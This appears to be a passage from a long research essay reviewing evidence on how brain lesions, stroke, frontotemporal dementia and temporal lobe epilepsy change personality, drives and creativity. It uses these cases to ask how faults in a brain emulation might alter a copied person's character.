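The sequence makes coincidence unlikely, and the behaviour is hard to explain as a reaction to illness because it began before he knew he was ill. But the tumour affected more than his character. He had trouble writing and copying drawings, and these problems also went away after surgery. He had been interested in pornography since adolescence, though he said he had not been interested in children, so the tumour may have weakened his control over existing desires as well as changing what he desired.

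### How often does it happen?

Doctors publish striking cases and seldom report on patients who changed little after a frontal lesion. To find out how common personality changes are, researchers need groups of patients and a standard way to describe the changes. Joseph Barrash and colleagues at the University of Iowa developed the Iowa Scales of Personality Change for this purpose. Someone who knows the patient well rates a list of the patient's traits before the damage and now. This comparison is valuable, although a relative may remember the patient's earlier traits too favorably.

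Using these scales, the Iowa group found several changes that reliably accompanied ventromedial damage on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs list blunted emotion, irritability, poor decisions, socially inappropriate behaviour, difficulty pursuing goals and a lack of insight into the change. These broadly match the changes seen in the single cases, so EVR was not an anomaly.

The clearest comparison between locations comes from people with head injuries. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covers 1,027 people who underwent forensic assessment:

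| Location of damage | People | With a personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal or temporal lobe, or both | 545 | 287 (52.7%) |
| Neither lobe | 482 | 53 (11.0%) |

Personality disorder was almost five times as common after frontal or temporal damage as after damage elsewhere, but nearly half of the people with frontal or temporal damage did not receive the diagnosis. Neither percentage should be taken as a general rate, because people who reach a forensic assessor are an unusual group, some may have had a reason to exaggerate, and a blow to the head can injure fibres far from the damage visible on a scan. The figures also don't show how many of the 287 people had kept their intelligence and memory, which would be the most useful number here.

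Researchers are less sure whether damage to particular places produces particular kinds of change. A 2026 review, *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, calls the evidence for such links poor. In the case studies it collected, frontal damage was common across the different kinds of change. All five impulsive patients had it, and so did all five apathetic patients, although impulsiveness and apathy are nearly opposites. Five patients in each group are too few to settle much.

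### Stroke

Many of the patients in the ventromedial studies had strokes or bleeding from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery), so the personality changes are not unique to tumours. In one group of ten that Schneider and Koenigs describe, seven had a burst aneurysm and three had a stroke. *Investigations of Personality Trait in Subacute Post-Stroke Patients* mentions poor motivation, apathy, self-centredness and less awareness of other people's needs among stroke patients in general. Some become disinhibited or aggressive.

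Strokes deep in the brain are relevant here because they can be very small. When Kailash Bhatia and David Marsden reviewed published cases of damage to the basal ganglia in 1994, they found that lesions of the caudate nucleus, a deep structure with strong connections to the frontal lobes, disturbed behaviour more often than movement. The most common result was abulia, a loss of initiative and spontaneous feeling, while disinhibition was less common. A small stroke in the front or middle of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, can also make someone apathetic, but it often damages memory as well, so the thalamic cases are weaker examples of character changing while other abilities stay intact.

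Relatives tend to describe milder changes. In a small 2004 study by Jon Stone and colleagues, carers reported that stroke patients had less patience, more frustration and lower confidence than before.

### Brain damage or the experience of being ill

Depression and anxiety are common after stroke, and a depressed person may seem cold or selfish to their family.

But illness, grief and disability probably don't explain most of the change after ventromedial damage. In the Shanghai study, both groups had suffered head injuries and been assessed, yet the rate of personality disorder differed greatly with the location of the damage. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as the severity of their injuries, but only a large difference would explain a gap of that size.

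Depression is an especially poor explanation for these changes in character. Schneider and Koenigs report that among Vietnam veterans with penetrating head wounds, those with ventromedial damage had reduced rates of depression. The evidence on mood is mixed, since another study found more negative feeling in such patients overall. Still, if losing this region seems to protect some people from depression, depression is unlikely to explain the changes in character that follow. EVR's history is also evidence against it. His personality changed before the operation, and his divorces and dismissals came after it, though they may well have made him worse.

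It is harder to be confident that a stroke outside these regions has directly changed a patient's character. If the only evidence is that the patient has become short-tempered since losing the ability to speak, it would be rash to draw that conclusion.

### Patients who improved

Brain damage does not always make character worse. Loring and Meador describe KM, who fractured his skull at 16 and injured both frontal lobes. He developed severe epilepsy and became violent, stubborn and destructive. He seemed to enjoy frightening the neighbours, and would pretend to be in one of his rages.

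When KM was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes to control his seizures. Two months later KM's IQ had risen from 83 to 94, though this may be because he took a different form of the test the second time. His temper improved enormously. He became considerate and good-humoured, joined the army, and six years after the operation was one of the more popular people in his village. His relatives said he was his "old self".

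The operation removed far more tissue than the accident had damaged, so the amount of missing brain can't explain how KM behaved. More likely, the scarred tissue was disrupting healthy regions with abnormal signals, and KM was better off without it. If that is right, a malfunctioning part of an emulation might do more harm than a missing one.

KM regained a character he had lost, but some people seem to end up with a better character than they had before. King and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event* (2020), asked relatives and friends to rate 97 patients and looked for those who had improved in at least one respect. Improvement was most consistently linked to damage at the very front of both frontal lobes and in part of the right upper outer prefrontal cortex. The patients who improved tended to have had more disturbed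 personalities beforehand, so they had more room to improve. An emulation that changed someone in this way would still be inaccurate, even though their family might be grateful for the change.

### How small were the lesions?

The famous patients' brain injuries were not small. In *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012) fitted brain scans of 110 healthy men to the shape of Gage's skull and passed a computer model of the iron through them. On average, it destroyed about 4% of the grey matter of the cortex and 11% of the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so 4% would be around 600 million. The estimate excludes any damage from the infection and assumes that the iron stayed on the left side, whereas in an earlier reconstruction it injured both sides.

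EVR's tumour was large enough to press on both frontal lobes. Lesions in the group studies vary between patients and usually cover both the underside and the inner face of the frontal lobes. Damage confined to the ventromedial cortex on both sides is extremely rare. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes one such patient, MJ, who had held a fairly demanding job before a traumatic brain haemorrhage. He developed personality disturbances, and the rest of his brain looked intact on a scan. His case suggests that damage to this region alone can change someone's personality, although even his lesion included several areas of cortex on each side.

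The deep strokes can most fairly be called small. Neurologists traditionally call them "lacunar" if they are up to about 15 millimetres across, or less than two cubic centimetres in volume. Even a stroke of this size would destroy many millions of cells, and in the wrong place it can leave someone without initiative. The usual result is apathy, often with some loss of memory or attention, rather than the cruelty or recklessness that people fear in a flawed copy.

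## Why does frontotemporal dementia damage social conduct before memory?

The first signs of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) are usually changes in conduct, empathy and self-control. Neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes die over several years, and some kinds seem to die sooner than others. A stroke or an operation, by contrast, usually destroys every kind of cell in the affected area. The disease may therefore resemble an emulation that gets one type of neuron wrong more closely than a stroke or an operation does.

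### Early course and diagnosis

Many patients are of working age when the disease begins. Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, collected the records of patients from 16 brain banks, where pathologists had confirmed the degeneration. On average, symptoms began at age 58, doctors first evaluated the patients about three years later, and the patients died nearly eight years after symptoms began.

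Relatives tend to notice the change before doctors do. A man may stop asking how his wife is, make crude remarks to strangers, or eat a whole packet of biscuits at a sitting. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* mentions patients who lose their jobs and seem untroubled, so the disease can blunt feelings about their own lives as well as sympathy for others. A few patients take up art for the first time, and many don't realise they have changed. About half of patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis, according to Urso, Giannoni-Luza and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*.

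Rascovsky's international group defined six features that doctors should look for. Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Fourteen years later*, counted how often each one appeared in 110 patients at their first visit to a clinic in Sydney:

| Feature | Examples | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy or inertia | Loss of interest, failure to start things | 89% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Little response to other people's needs, less warmth | 83% |
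| Disinhibition | Bad manners, rash or careless acts | 81% |
| Changes in eating | Binges, new food preferences, putting inedible things in the mouth | 81% |
| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | Rituals, repeated movements or phrases | 53% |
| A particular cognitive profile | Poor planning and mental control, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 15% |

A patient who is getting worse and has any three of the six features meets the criteria for "possible" bvFTD. Five of the features are behavioural, so someone can qualify without doing badly on any cognitive test. "Probable" bvFTD also requires a decline in everyday functioning and a brain scan that shows shrinkage or low activity in the frontal lobes or the front of the temporal lobes. A "definite" diagnosis requires a tissue examination or a known disease-causing mutation.

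Of 137 people with confirmed disease, 86% met the new criteria for possible bvFTD and 76% met those for probable bvFTD, while only 53% met the previous criteria, from 1998. The doctors who rated the records were not blind to the diagnosis, which may have inflated all three figures.

The criteria should also rule out people who have something else. Urso and colleagues pooled nine studies and found that a diagnosis of probable bvFTD identified 90% of true cases and correctly excluded 85% of other people. Possible bvFTD identified 94% but excluded only 60%, although the 60% figure comes from three studies and is very uncertain. bvFTD was most often confused with Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric disorders. A change in conduct that looks like bvFTD is therefore quite often something else, especially if the person hasn't had a brain scan.

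### How well does memory hold up?

The contrast between conduct and memory comes partly from how the disease is defined. The 1998 criteria excluded anyone with severe memory loss early on, so researchers who used them were bound to find memory fairly well preserved at first. Rascovsky and colleagues dropped the exclusion but kept "relative sparing" of memory as part of the sixth feature.

Some patients do lose their memory early. Fifteen of the 137 people with confirmed disease had severe amnesia near the start. Of the 19 who did not meet even the criteria for possible bvFTD, ten had marked memory problems, and doctors had initially diagnosed six of them with Alzheimer's disease. These patients tended to be older.

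Executive function, which includes planning, suffers more often than memory. Among 120 patients with clear enough records, 114 had executive deficits, while 89 had relatively spared memory. The raters compared each patient's memory with the same patient's executive problems, not with a healthy person's memory.

The Sydney results give less support to the usual contrast between damaged conduct and spared memory. Piguet and colleagues found memory deficits in 69 of their 110 patients (63%) and executive deficits in 80. Only 16 had the textbook combination of poor executive function with good memory and spatial skills. The patients had been ill for more than four years on average, so some may have had better memories earlier. A few may also have had a different disease, because eight of the 27 whose brains pathologists later examined had Alzheimer's pathology. Piguet and colleagues propose removing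 spared memory and spatial skills from the diagnostic criteria and adding the breakdown of social functioning.

Fourteen patients, about one in eight, had no deficit in executive function, memory or spatial skills. They come closest to the person whose character changes while intelligence and memory stay intact, and they could well score normally on early tests. In most patients, conduct changes conspicuously while other abilities decline less, or later. An emulation with this more common pattern of faults would probably show some weakness in planning if its builders looked for it.

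### Where the disease starts

The leading explanation for this order is that the disease starts in a part of the brain that matters more to social feeling than to memory. In the affected neurons, a protein (tau, TDP-43 or FUS, depending on the patient) becomes abnormal and forms clumps. Since all three can produce much the same symptoms, the location of the damage seems to matter more than which protein is involved.

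The earliest damage is usually in the core of the salience network, in the anterior cingulate and the frontoinsula, which is part of the anterior insula. *The von Economo neurons in frontoinsular and anterior cingulate cortex* (Allman, Tetreault and colleagues, 2010) reviews many experiments in which these regions became active during social events. The anterior insula and cingulate respond when people feel embarrassed, guilty or sorry for someone in pain. The right frontoinsula responds when a mother hears a distressed baby cry. If these regions stop working properly, a patient could see that his wife is crying and remember why, but not feel that it matters.

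Both regions also contain von Economo neurons, which are large, spindle-shaped cells with a single main branch at each end, unlike the more common pyramidal neurons, which have several branches at the base. Among primates, only humans and the other great apes have von Economo neurons in substantial numbers, though whales and elephants have them too. Their exact function is unknown, but Allman and colleagues suggest that they collect signals from a narrow column of cortex and relay them quickly to other parts of the brain. The cells also contain chemical messengers that signal fullness after eating, so losing them might help explain why many patients overeat.

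William Seeley and other researchers have proposed that the disease begins in these vulnerable cells and then spreads along the salience network. The hippocampus is not part of the network's core, so memory would tend to suffer later. Alzheimer's disease usually starts in and around the hippocampus, which would explain why it tends to damage memory before social conduct.

Where the disease starts is better established than how it comes to affect other regions. Pathologists see each brain only once, after death, and damage across connected regions would look much the same whether the disease had spread from one to the next or all of them were vulnerable for some shared reason.

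### Counting the cells

Seeley, Carlin and colleagues (2006), in *Early frontotemporal dementia targets neurons unique to apes and humans*, counted von Economo neurons in the anterior cingulate of seven people with frontotemporal dementia, five with Alzheimer's disease and seven without neurological disease. The frontotemporal patients had 74% fewer of these neurons per section than the healthy group, and many of the surviving cells were misshapen. General neuron loss could not account for the drop. The Alzheimer's patients had normal numbers.

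The same research group then examined the frontoinsula in nine people with bvFTD, five with Alzheimer's disease and seven controls (*Selective frontoinsular von Economo neuron and fork cell loss*, 2011). Three of the nine had died of motor neuron disease while their dementia was still very mild, so the researchers could study an unusually early stage. They again found a selective loss of von Economo neurons, along with a loss of fork cells, a related type. Patients who had lost more of these cells on the right side had more severe behavioural symptoms. In *Neurons selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia reveal early stage TDP-43 pathobiology* (2019), Nana, Sidhu and colleagues traced the early stages of TDP-43 disease inside both kinds of cell.

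An independent team in Sweden found a smaller effect in a larger sample. Santillo, Nilsson and Englund (2013), in *von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia*, counted cells in the right anterior cingulate of 21 people with bvFTD, 10 with Alzheimer's disease and 10 without dementia, without knowing whose tissue they were looking at. For every 10,000 neighbouring neurons, people without dementia had an average of 501 von Economo neurons and Alzheimer's patients had 352. Patients with bvFTD had 233, which is 54% fewer than the people without dementia.

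The Swedish Alzheimer's patients fell in between, and did not differ significantly from the bvFTD group as a whole. The difference became significant when the team looked only at the 13 bvFTD brains with milder shrinkage. Oddly, the more shrunken brains had more von Economo neurons relative to neighbouring neurons. This would make sense if the von Economo neurons die first and their neighbours die later, but Santillo and colleagues also mention that the cells are harder to count in badly damaged tissue.

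### Does losing them cause the symptoms?

These cells could die early without being the reason that patients change. *The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that they make up only 1–2% of the neurons in their layer of the anterior cingulate, too few to explain how severely the region shrinks. Gami-Patel, van Dijken and colleagues (2019), in *Von Economo neurons are part of a larger neuronal population*, studied 16 patients with a *C9orf72* mutation and found that some of the neighbouring pyramidal neurons were also vulnerable.

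The largest of these counts, reported in *The severity of behavioural symptoms in FTD*, covers the brains of 66 people with frontotemporal dementia and gives mixed support to the idea. People with fewer von Economo neurons tended to have had worse behavioural symptoms early in the disease. But the 24 people whose disease involved tau had no significant loss of these neurons. The earlier studies, by contrast, found losses whichever protein was involved, although Santillo's sample had only five tau cases. Since many people with typical bvFTD have the tau form, their conduct can apparently change without a marked loss of these cells.

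Alzheimer's disease offers another test, because in some patients it mainly affects behaviour. Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues counted cells in the anterior cingulate of such patients and found no selective loss of von Economo neurons (*The behavioral variant of Alzheimer’s disease does not show a selective loss*, 2022).

Some evidence on the other side comes from people who never had dementia. Allman and colleagues describe two people born without all or part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. One had 90% fewer von Economo neurons than other adults, and the other had 50% fewer. People with this condition often misread social cues and have rather superficial relationships. But their brains are unusual in other ways too. Counts in autistic people have also ranged from far below normal to well above it.

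The loss of von Economo neurons is a good marker of where the disease begins in many patients, and it may contribute to the symptoms. But the evidence that it is the main cause is weak, and damage to the surrounding region as a whole is a safer explanation.

### What share of the brain is this?

Published counts make it possible to work out how small this population of cells is. Allman and colleagues estimated the numbers in a man of 58 by sampling thin sections of his brain. He had 218,375 von Economo neurons in the frontoinsula, counting both hemispheres, and 377,920 in the anterior cingulate, which makes 596,295 altogether. Their share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons was therefore:

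596,295 ÷ 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000007, or 0.0007%

That is about one neuron in 144,000. The totals for two other adults in the same study come to about 450,000 and 530,000.

Suppose the man had developed bvFTD and lost 74% of his von Economo neurons in the cingulate, as in Seeley's patients, and 55% in the frontoinsula, the figure that Santillo and colleagues quote. He would have lost about 400,000 cells, or fewer than one in 200,000 of his neurons. The iron that went through Phineas Gage's head probably destroyed more than a thousand times as many. The true number of von Economo neurons is somewhat higher than these totals, because the cells also occur in several other places, including the hippocampal formation (González-Acosta, Escobar and colleagues, 2018, *Von Economo Neurons in the Human Medial Frontopolar Cortex*).

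We can't conclude that losing 400,000 neurons is enough to change someone's character, because no known patient has lost only these cells. By the time a doctor diagnoses bvFTD, many other neurons have usually died or begun to malfunction. A more cautious calculation would count every neuron in the two areas. The man of 58 had about 60 million of them, still only 0.07% of the neurons in the brain. Even that count may be too low for a patient whose frontal lobes have visibly shrunk.

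The calculation does show that an overall accuracy score could be a poor guide to an emulation's character. A team could model 99.999% of a brain's neurons correctly and still get every von Economo neuron wrong. This could easily happen if the cell-sorting software classified them as pyramidal neurons. Whether the copy would then behave differently depends on what the cells do, which is unknown. A mouse emulation would not answer the question, because mice have no neurons of this shape, although Allman and colleagues think some cells in the mouse insula may be related to them.

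### Knowing the rules and breaking them

People with bvFTD often know what they ought to do. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* summarises a comparison of 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms and could judge impersonal dilemmas. The frontotemporal patients had trouble only with quick, emotionally driven judgments.

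One of the tests asks people to rate acts on a scale from "not wrong" to "severely wrong". *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients' ratings were not significantly worse than other people's, but the patients identified less with others emotionally and tended to solve dilemmas without emotional involvement. Allman and colleagues cite a large study of empathy by Katherine Rankin and colleagues, in which concern for others was greatly reduced in frontotemporal dementia, while in Alzheimer's disease it varied but was not significantly lower than normal.

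The patients may still feel emotion when they make moral choices. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, examined how patients explained their own moral choices. The study included only seven patients and seven healthy people, but the patients did express emotion, and more of it was positive than negative. Approaching a terrible choice rather cheerfully is a different problem from feeling nothing, though both might lead to the same answer to a dilemma.

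Outside the laboratory, some patients break the law. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues in Sweden have produced much of the evidence. A study of theirs from 2015 used patients' records, and Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, then looked at patients whose diagnosis an autopsy had confirmed. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports the later results:

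| | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal behaviour | 42% | 14.9% |
| Repeated criminal behaviour, among those with any | 82% | 53.3% |
| Socially inappropriate behaviour | 74.8% | 56.4% |

A German review, *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*, also reports criminal behaviour in 37–57% of patients with frontotemporal dementia, compared with 5–12% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Frontotemporal patients who offend steal, break traffic laws, and commit sexual and violent offences. Alzheimer's patients more often forget to pay a bill or cause an accident in a confusing traffic situation, so their offences usually reflect lost ability more than changed motives.

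For socially inappropriate behaviour the gap is much narrower. More than half of the Alzheimer's patients showed some, so Alzheimer's disease evidently damages conduct too. Frontotemporal dementia seems distinctive in how early the trouble starts. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a meta-analysis, found that before diagnosis, law-breaking seems to be more common among patients than in the general population, and that it declines afterwards. It may decline because the disease makes people more apathetic or because their families begin to supervise them.

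The protein involved may also matter. In Liljegren's later study, criminal behaviour was about nine times as strongly associated with non-tau forms of the disease, such as TDP-43, as with the tau form. The count of 66 brains found a loss of von Economo neurons in those same non-tau forms. This suggests a link between the neuron loss and the behaviour, but the two findings come from different groups of patients, and the proteins also affect many other cells.

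### People who never decline

Some people have all the outward signs of bvFTD but never develop dementia. Neurologists call this the phenocopy syndrome. *The behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia phenocopy syndrome is a distinct entity* (Devenney, Swinn and colleagues, 2018) followed 89 people in Cambridge who had met the criteria for possible bvFTD. Over at least three years, 63 progressed to probable bvFTD. The other 26 did not, and their brain scans stayed normal. The researchers managed to trace six of these 26 people 13 to 21 years after their first visit, and all six were living at home without dementia.

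Carers had described these people's behaviour as at least as disturbed as that of patients with probable bvFTD. But they averaged 89 out of 100 on a general cognitive test, compared with 73 for those patients. Nearly all of them were men. The cause is unknown, but Devenney and colleagues suspect a mixture of long-standing personality traits, psychiatric problems and stressful life events.

A rare exception shows how hard it can be to tell the two groups apart. A man in his sixties came to the clinic after two years of changed behaviour. His brain scans were normal, and his behaviour and test score improved slightly over time, but he carried the *C9orf72* mutation, a common genetic cause of frontotemporal dementia. He died of something else, and nobody examined his brain, so it remains unclear whether he had a very slow form of the disease.

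Phenocopies weaken the older evidence that memory survives in bvFTD. They tend to have good memories, so a sample that includes many of them will make the disease look less damaging to memory than it is. *Phenocopy syndrome of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* describes a group of 62 patients, 23 of whom were phenocopies. The most trustworthy figures therefore come from patients with shrinkage visible on a scan or a diagnosis confirmed at autopsy. Everyone in the Sydney group had such shrinkage, and most had some trouble with memory.

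## Can brain damage create new drives and interests?

Most of the patients described so far lost something, such as restraint, sympathy or initiative. The schoolteacher with the orbitofrontal tumour is a less clear case, because the tumour may have given him a new desire. An emulation with weaker self-control would still want roughly what the original wanted, and an apathetic one might do very little. But an emulation with a new desire could use all of the original's knowledge and intelligence to pursue something the original never cared about.

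Brain damage sometimes seems to create a new interest. A few people develop a passion for fine food after an injury to the right frontal lobe, and some drugs for Parkinson's disease can set off compulsive gambling. Researchers have written much more about people with epilepsy who become very religious or write compulsively, and about people with frontotemporal dementia who start to make art.

### The temporal lobe personality

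In temporal lobe epilepsy, seizures start in the temporal lobe, often in or near the hippocampus. In *The interictal behavior syndrome of temporal lobe epilepsy* (1975), Stephen Waxman and Norman Geschwind argued that many people with this condition also behave distinctively between seizures. Their sexual behaviour changes, they take an unusual interest in religion, and they write or draw at great length. Neurologists call the compulsive writing hypergraphia. One of Waxman and Geschwind's patients made lists of her relatives, her likes and dislikes, and the furniture in her flat. In *Hypergraphia in temporal lobe epilepsy* (2009), Kalamangalam describes a patient who spent much of her time in hospital writing a letter to her husband, which was 29 pages long and still unfinished when she went home.

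Geschwind (1979), in *Behavioural changes in temporal lobe epilepsy*, also described irritability and a preoccupation with moral and philosophical questions, which was often surprising given the patient's education. Sex drive usually fell. Many of these patients coped well, so Geschwind called the pattern a personality syndrome rather than a disorder. Nobody knew how common it was.

The religious feeling is sometimes part of the seizure itself. Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith*, report that between 0.4% and 3.1% of people with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, have religious experiences during a seizure. About 1.3% of people with epilepsy have them shortly afterwards. These experiences pass within seconds or days. Only a lasting change in belief would count as a change of character, and Bazarra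 Castro and colleagues say that such a change can persist even after treatment has stopped the seizures.

David Bear and Paul Fedio tried to measure the syndrome in *Quantitative Analysis of Interictal Behavior in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (1977). Patients rated themselves on 18 traits, and observers rated them on the same ones. The patients described themselves as humourless, dependent and obsessional. In the observers' ratings, they stood out for roundabout speech, philosophical interests and anger. Patients whose seizures began on the right side had more emotional traits, while those whose seizures began on the left had more intellectual ones.

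Bear and Fedio compared the patients with healthy people and with people who had neuromuscular disorders. The second group was a sensible control for the effects of chronic illness, but neither group had seizures. A later study, *Comparison of personality characteristics on the bear-fedio inventory* (2012), gave the questionnaire to 41 people with temporal lobe epilepsy and 37 people with psychogenic seizures, which look like epilepsy but have psychological causes. Both groups had similarly high scores, except that people with epilepsy more often reported at least one sign of hypergraphia. If people without epileptic discharges have much the same profile, the profile can't be specific to the temporal lobe.

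The syndrome is hard to test because its definition is so broad. Geschwind counted both religious conversion and a strongly argued lack of religious feeling as signs of it, and *Epilepsy and the “dark” literature of the Greek novelist Demosthenes Voutyras* likewise mentions deeply felt atheism. Almost anyone with firm views about religion could therefore qualify.

The features also don't reliably occur together. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* identified a partial version of the syndrome in people with degenerative brain diseases. Hypergraphia occurred with compulsive puzzles, games of solitaire and excessive attention to detail, and with damage in the temporal lobes, but loss of sexual interest was not a strong part of the pattern. In *Behavioral phenotypes of temporal lobe epilepsy*, Hermann, Struck and colleagues (2021) sorted 96 patients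 with temporal lobe epilepsy by their psychiatric symptoms and found three groups, one of which had no more symptoms than healthy people. Their checklist did not cover religion or writing, so the study provides little evidence about Geschwind's traits.

Defenders of the syndrome make a fairly modest claim. Blumer (1999), in *Evidence supporting the temporal lobe epilepsy personality syndrome*, describes a deepening of emotion and a serious, ethical and spiritual manner, but says the changes are subtle in most patients. In 2024, Floros, Papagiannakis and colleagues, in *Associations between neurolinguistic deficits and personality traits in people with epilepsy*, still called the "epileptic personality" a controversial notion. There is reasonable evidence linking temporal lobe epilepsy to hypergraphia, but much weaker evidence that most of these patients share a single personality.

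### New artists

In the 1990s Bruce Miller and other neurologists noticed that a few people with frontotemporal dementia were becoming artists. For *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998), Miller, Cummings and colleagues interviewed 69 patients about their visual abilities and found that five had taken up art early in the disease. In four of the five, the damage was mainly in the front of the temporal lobes. In *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000), Miller's group compared 12 patients who had gained or kept a musical or visual ability with 46 who had not. The 12 did better on visual tasks and worse on verbal ones.

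*Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this kind. Its search of the records of 689 patients with frontotemporal dementia and related diseases found 17 (2.5%) with new or greatly changed artistic activity. The rate was highest, at 8 of 120 patients (6.7%), in the semantic variant, in which people gradually lose the meanings of words. The true rates may be higher, because doctors may not record that a patient has started painting.

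Eight of the 17 had no reported history of making art. Seven had shown some earlier interest in art, and two were already artists but changed their style. Most began at about the time of their first symptoms, and four began before any symptoms. The 17 had better memories than other patients at a similar stage, and averaged 27 out of 30 on a general cognitive test, compared with 23 for the others.

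Friedberg and colleagues looked for a mechanism by finding the most shrunken parts of each patient's brain. They then used scans of healthy people to find regions that normally become less active when those parts become more active. For all 17 artists, these regions included an area in the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, that helps with mental imagery and guiding the hand. The frontal and temporal lobes may normally suppress this area, which would then become more active as those lobes decline.

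However, a smaller version of the same area appeared in 45 of 51 patients who had not become artists, and a direct comparison found no difference between the two groups. If release occurs, it is evidently not enough to make someone paint. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that the person may also need latent talent or encouraging surroundings.

One woman happened to have brain scans 14 months apart, before and after she began to draw with coloured pencils. Between the scans, glucose use fell in her frontal and temporal regions and rose in her occipital area, as the release theory would predict. But Friedberg's team had no repeated scans from similar patients who did not make art, and months of drawing might themselves have changed how her visual regions worked.

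### An urge to make things, or a talent for it?

*Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physiotherapist whose behaviour changed when he was 53. He talked constantly, made sexual jokes and devoured ice cream. He also collected shells, scraps of metal and other rubbish, which he sewed and glued onto hats, shoes and clothes. His wife, a doctor, found the objects strangely beautiful and decided not to stop him, although some neighbours thought it shameful that he searched through bins.

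He plainly had a new drive, but it is harder to say whether he had a new talent. Miller and Hou (2004) report in *Portraits of Artists* that patients with frontotemporal dementia approach their art compulsively. Some stand at an easel for hours or repeat the same composition, and *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* calls their output prolific but emotionally flat. Shugart's *In FTD, Brain Atrophy Lifts Lid on Creative Circuits* reports that the activity can last eight years or more. Friedberg's artists liked bright colours and seldom concentrated on faces, and when they showed people or animals, the expressions were often bizarre. Two of them sculpted animals of no recognisable species, probably because they were forgetting what particular animals look like.

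Some neurologists doubt that this is creativity. In *Creativity in frontotemporal dementia*, Souza, Volle and colleagues (2009) compared 17 patients who had mainly frontal damage with 17 healthy people. The patients did poorly on tests of creativity, and the team later proposed that some apparently creative behaviour was really "pseudo-creative", a by-product of cognitive deficits. Didic and colleagues disagree, arguing that the physiotherapist's work was both new and valuable, since it helped him. That seems too broad a definition of "valuable", but few of Souza's patients may have been artists, so the tests don't establish what the artists could do.

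The urge to make things matters more to an emulation's character than the quality of the work. Someone who starts spending every day gluing shells onto hats has acquired a new purpose, whether the hats are good or bad.

### Where the damage lies

Several research groups have tried to link religious belief and creativity to the location of brain damage. They mostly use lesion network mapping, which uses scans of healthy people to estimate which regions the damaged area normally works with.

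Ferguson, Schaper and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Circuit for Spirituality and Religiosity*, applied it to 88 people who had answered questions about spiritual belief before and after surgery for a brain tumour. Brigham and Women's Hospital, where Ferguson works, reports that belief fell in 30 of them, rose in 29 and did not change in 29. So neither the surgery nor the fear of dying consistently made patients more religious. Whether belief rose or fell was related to how the damaged area connects with the periaqueductal gray, a part of the brainstem involved in pain and fear. A similar pattern appeared in 105 veterans with head wounds, though they had answered only one yes-or-no question about whether they were religious, decades after the injury.

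The same laboratory then studied fundamentalism, meaning rigid adherence to religious teachings that a person believes to be free of error. *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions* (Ferguson, Asp and colleagues, 2024) reports on 106 veterans and 84 patients from Iowa. Higher fundamentalism scores were associated with damage connected to a network mostly in the right hemisphere, including the orbitofrontal cortex. The maps from the two samples were closely correlated (0.82).

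That figure measures how well the two maps agree, not how well either one predicts a person's beliefs. When Ferguson and colleagues used the map from one sample to predict individual scores in the other, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.27, so the maps accounted for about 7–8% of the variation in scores. The location of the damage predicted nothing unless the researchers also considered its connections. The veterans answered the questions only once, about 40 years after they were wounded, so their scores cannot show that anyone's beliefs had changed.

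*Frontal lobe and religiousness* (Viana, Silva and colleagues, 2009) gives better evidence of change, though from a single patient. A woman of 84 fell and bruised both frontal lobes. Two weeks later she became far more devoted to Spiritism and began going to a spiritual centre every day. She had had no seizures, and one of the researchers had been her psychotherapist for four months before the fall. Still, a bad fall at that age might have made her think more about the afterlife even without brain damage.

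*Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* (Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) first combined 36 brain-imaging studies in which a total of 857 healthy people did creative tasks. The tasks activated many different places, but in 86% of the studies those places belonged to the same circuit. Activity in this circuit tends to rise when activity in the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, falls, and vice versa. Kutsche and colleagues speculate that the frontal pole normally holds creativity back, perhaps because it is involved in criticising ideas.

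They checked this against 56 patients with brain lesions. Those with damage to the frontal pole did best on creative tasks and those with damage to the side of the frontal lobe did worst, but the overall gain after frontal pole damage was not statistically significant. They also found that in the artists among Friedberg's patients, the shrunken areas had a modest negative connection with the places that creative tasks activate (Cohen's *d* = −0.36, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). In the non-artists there was essentially none (*d* = 0.03). Each group was compared with zero, not with the other group, so this is weak evidence that the artists' brains differed.

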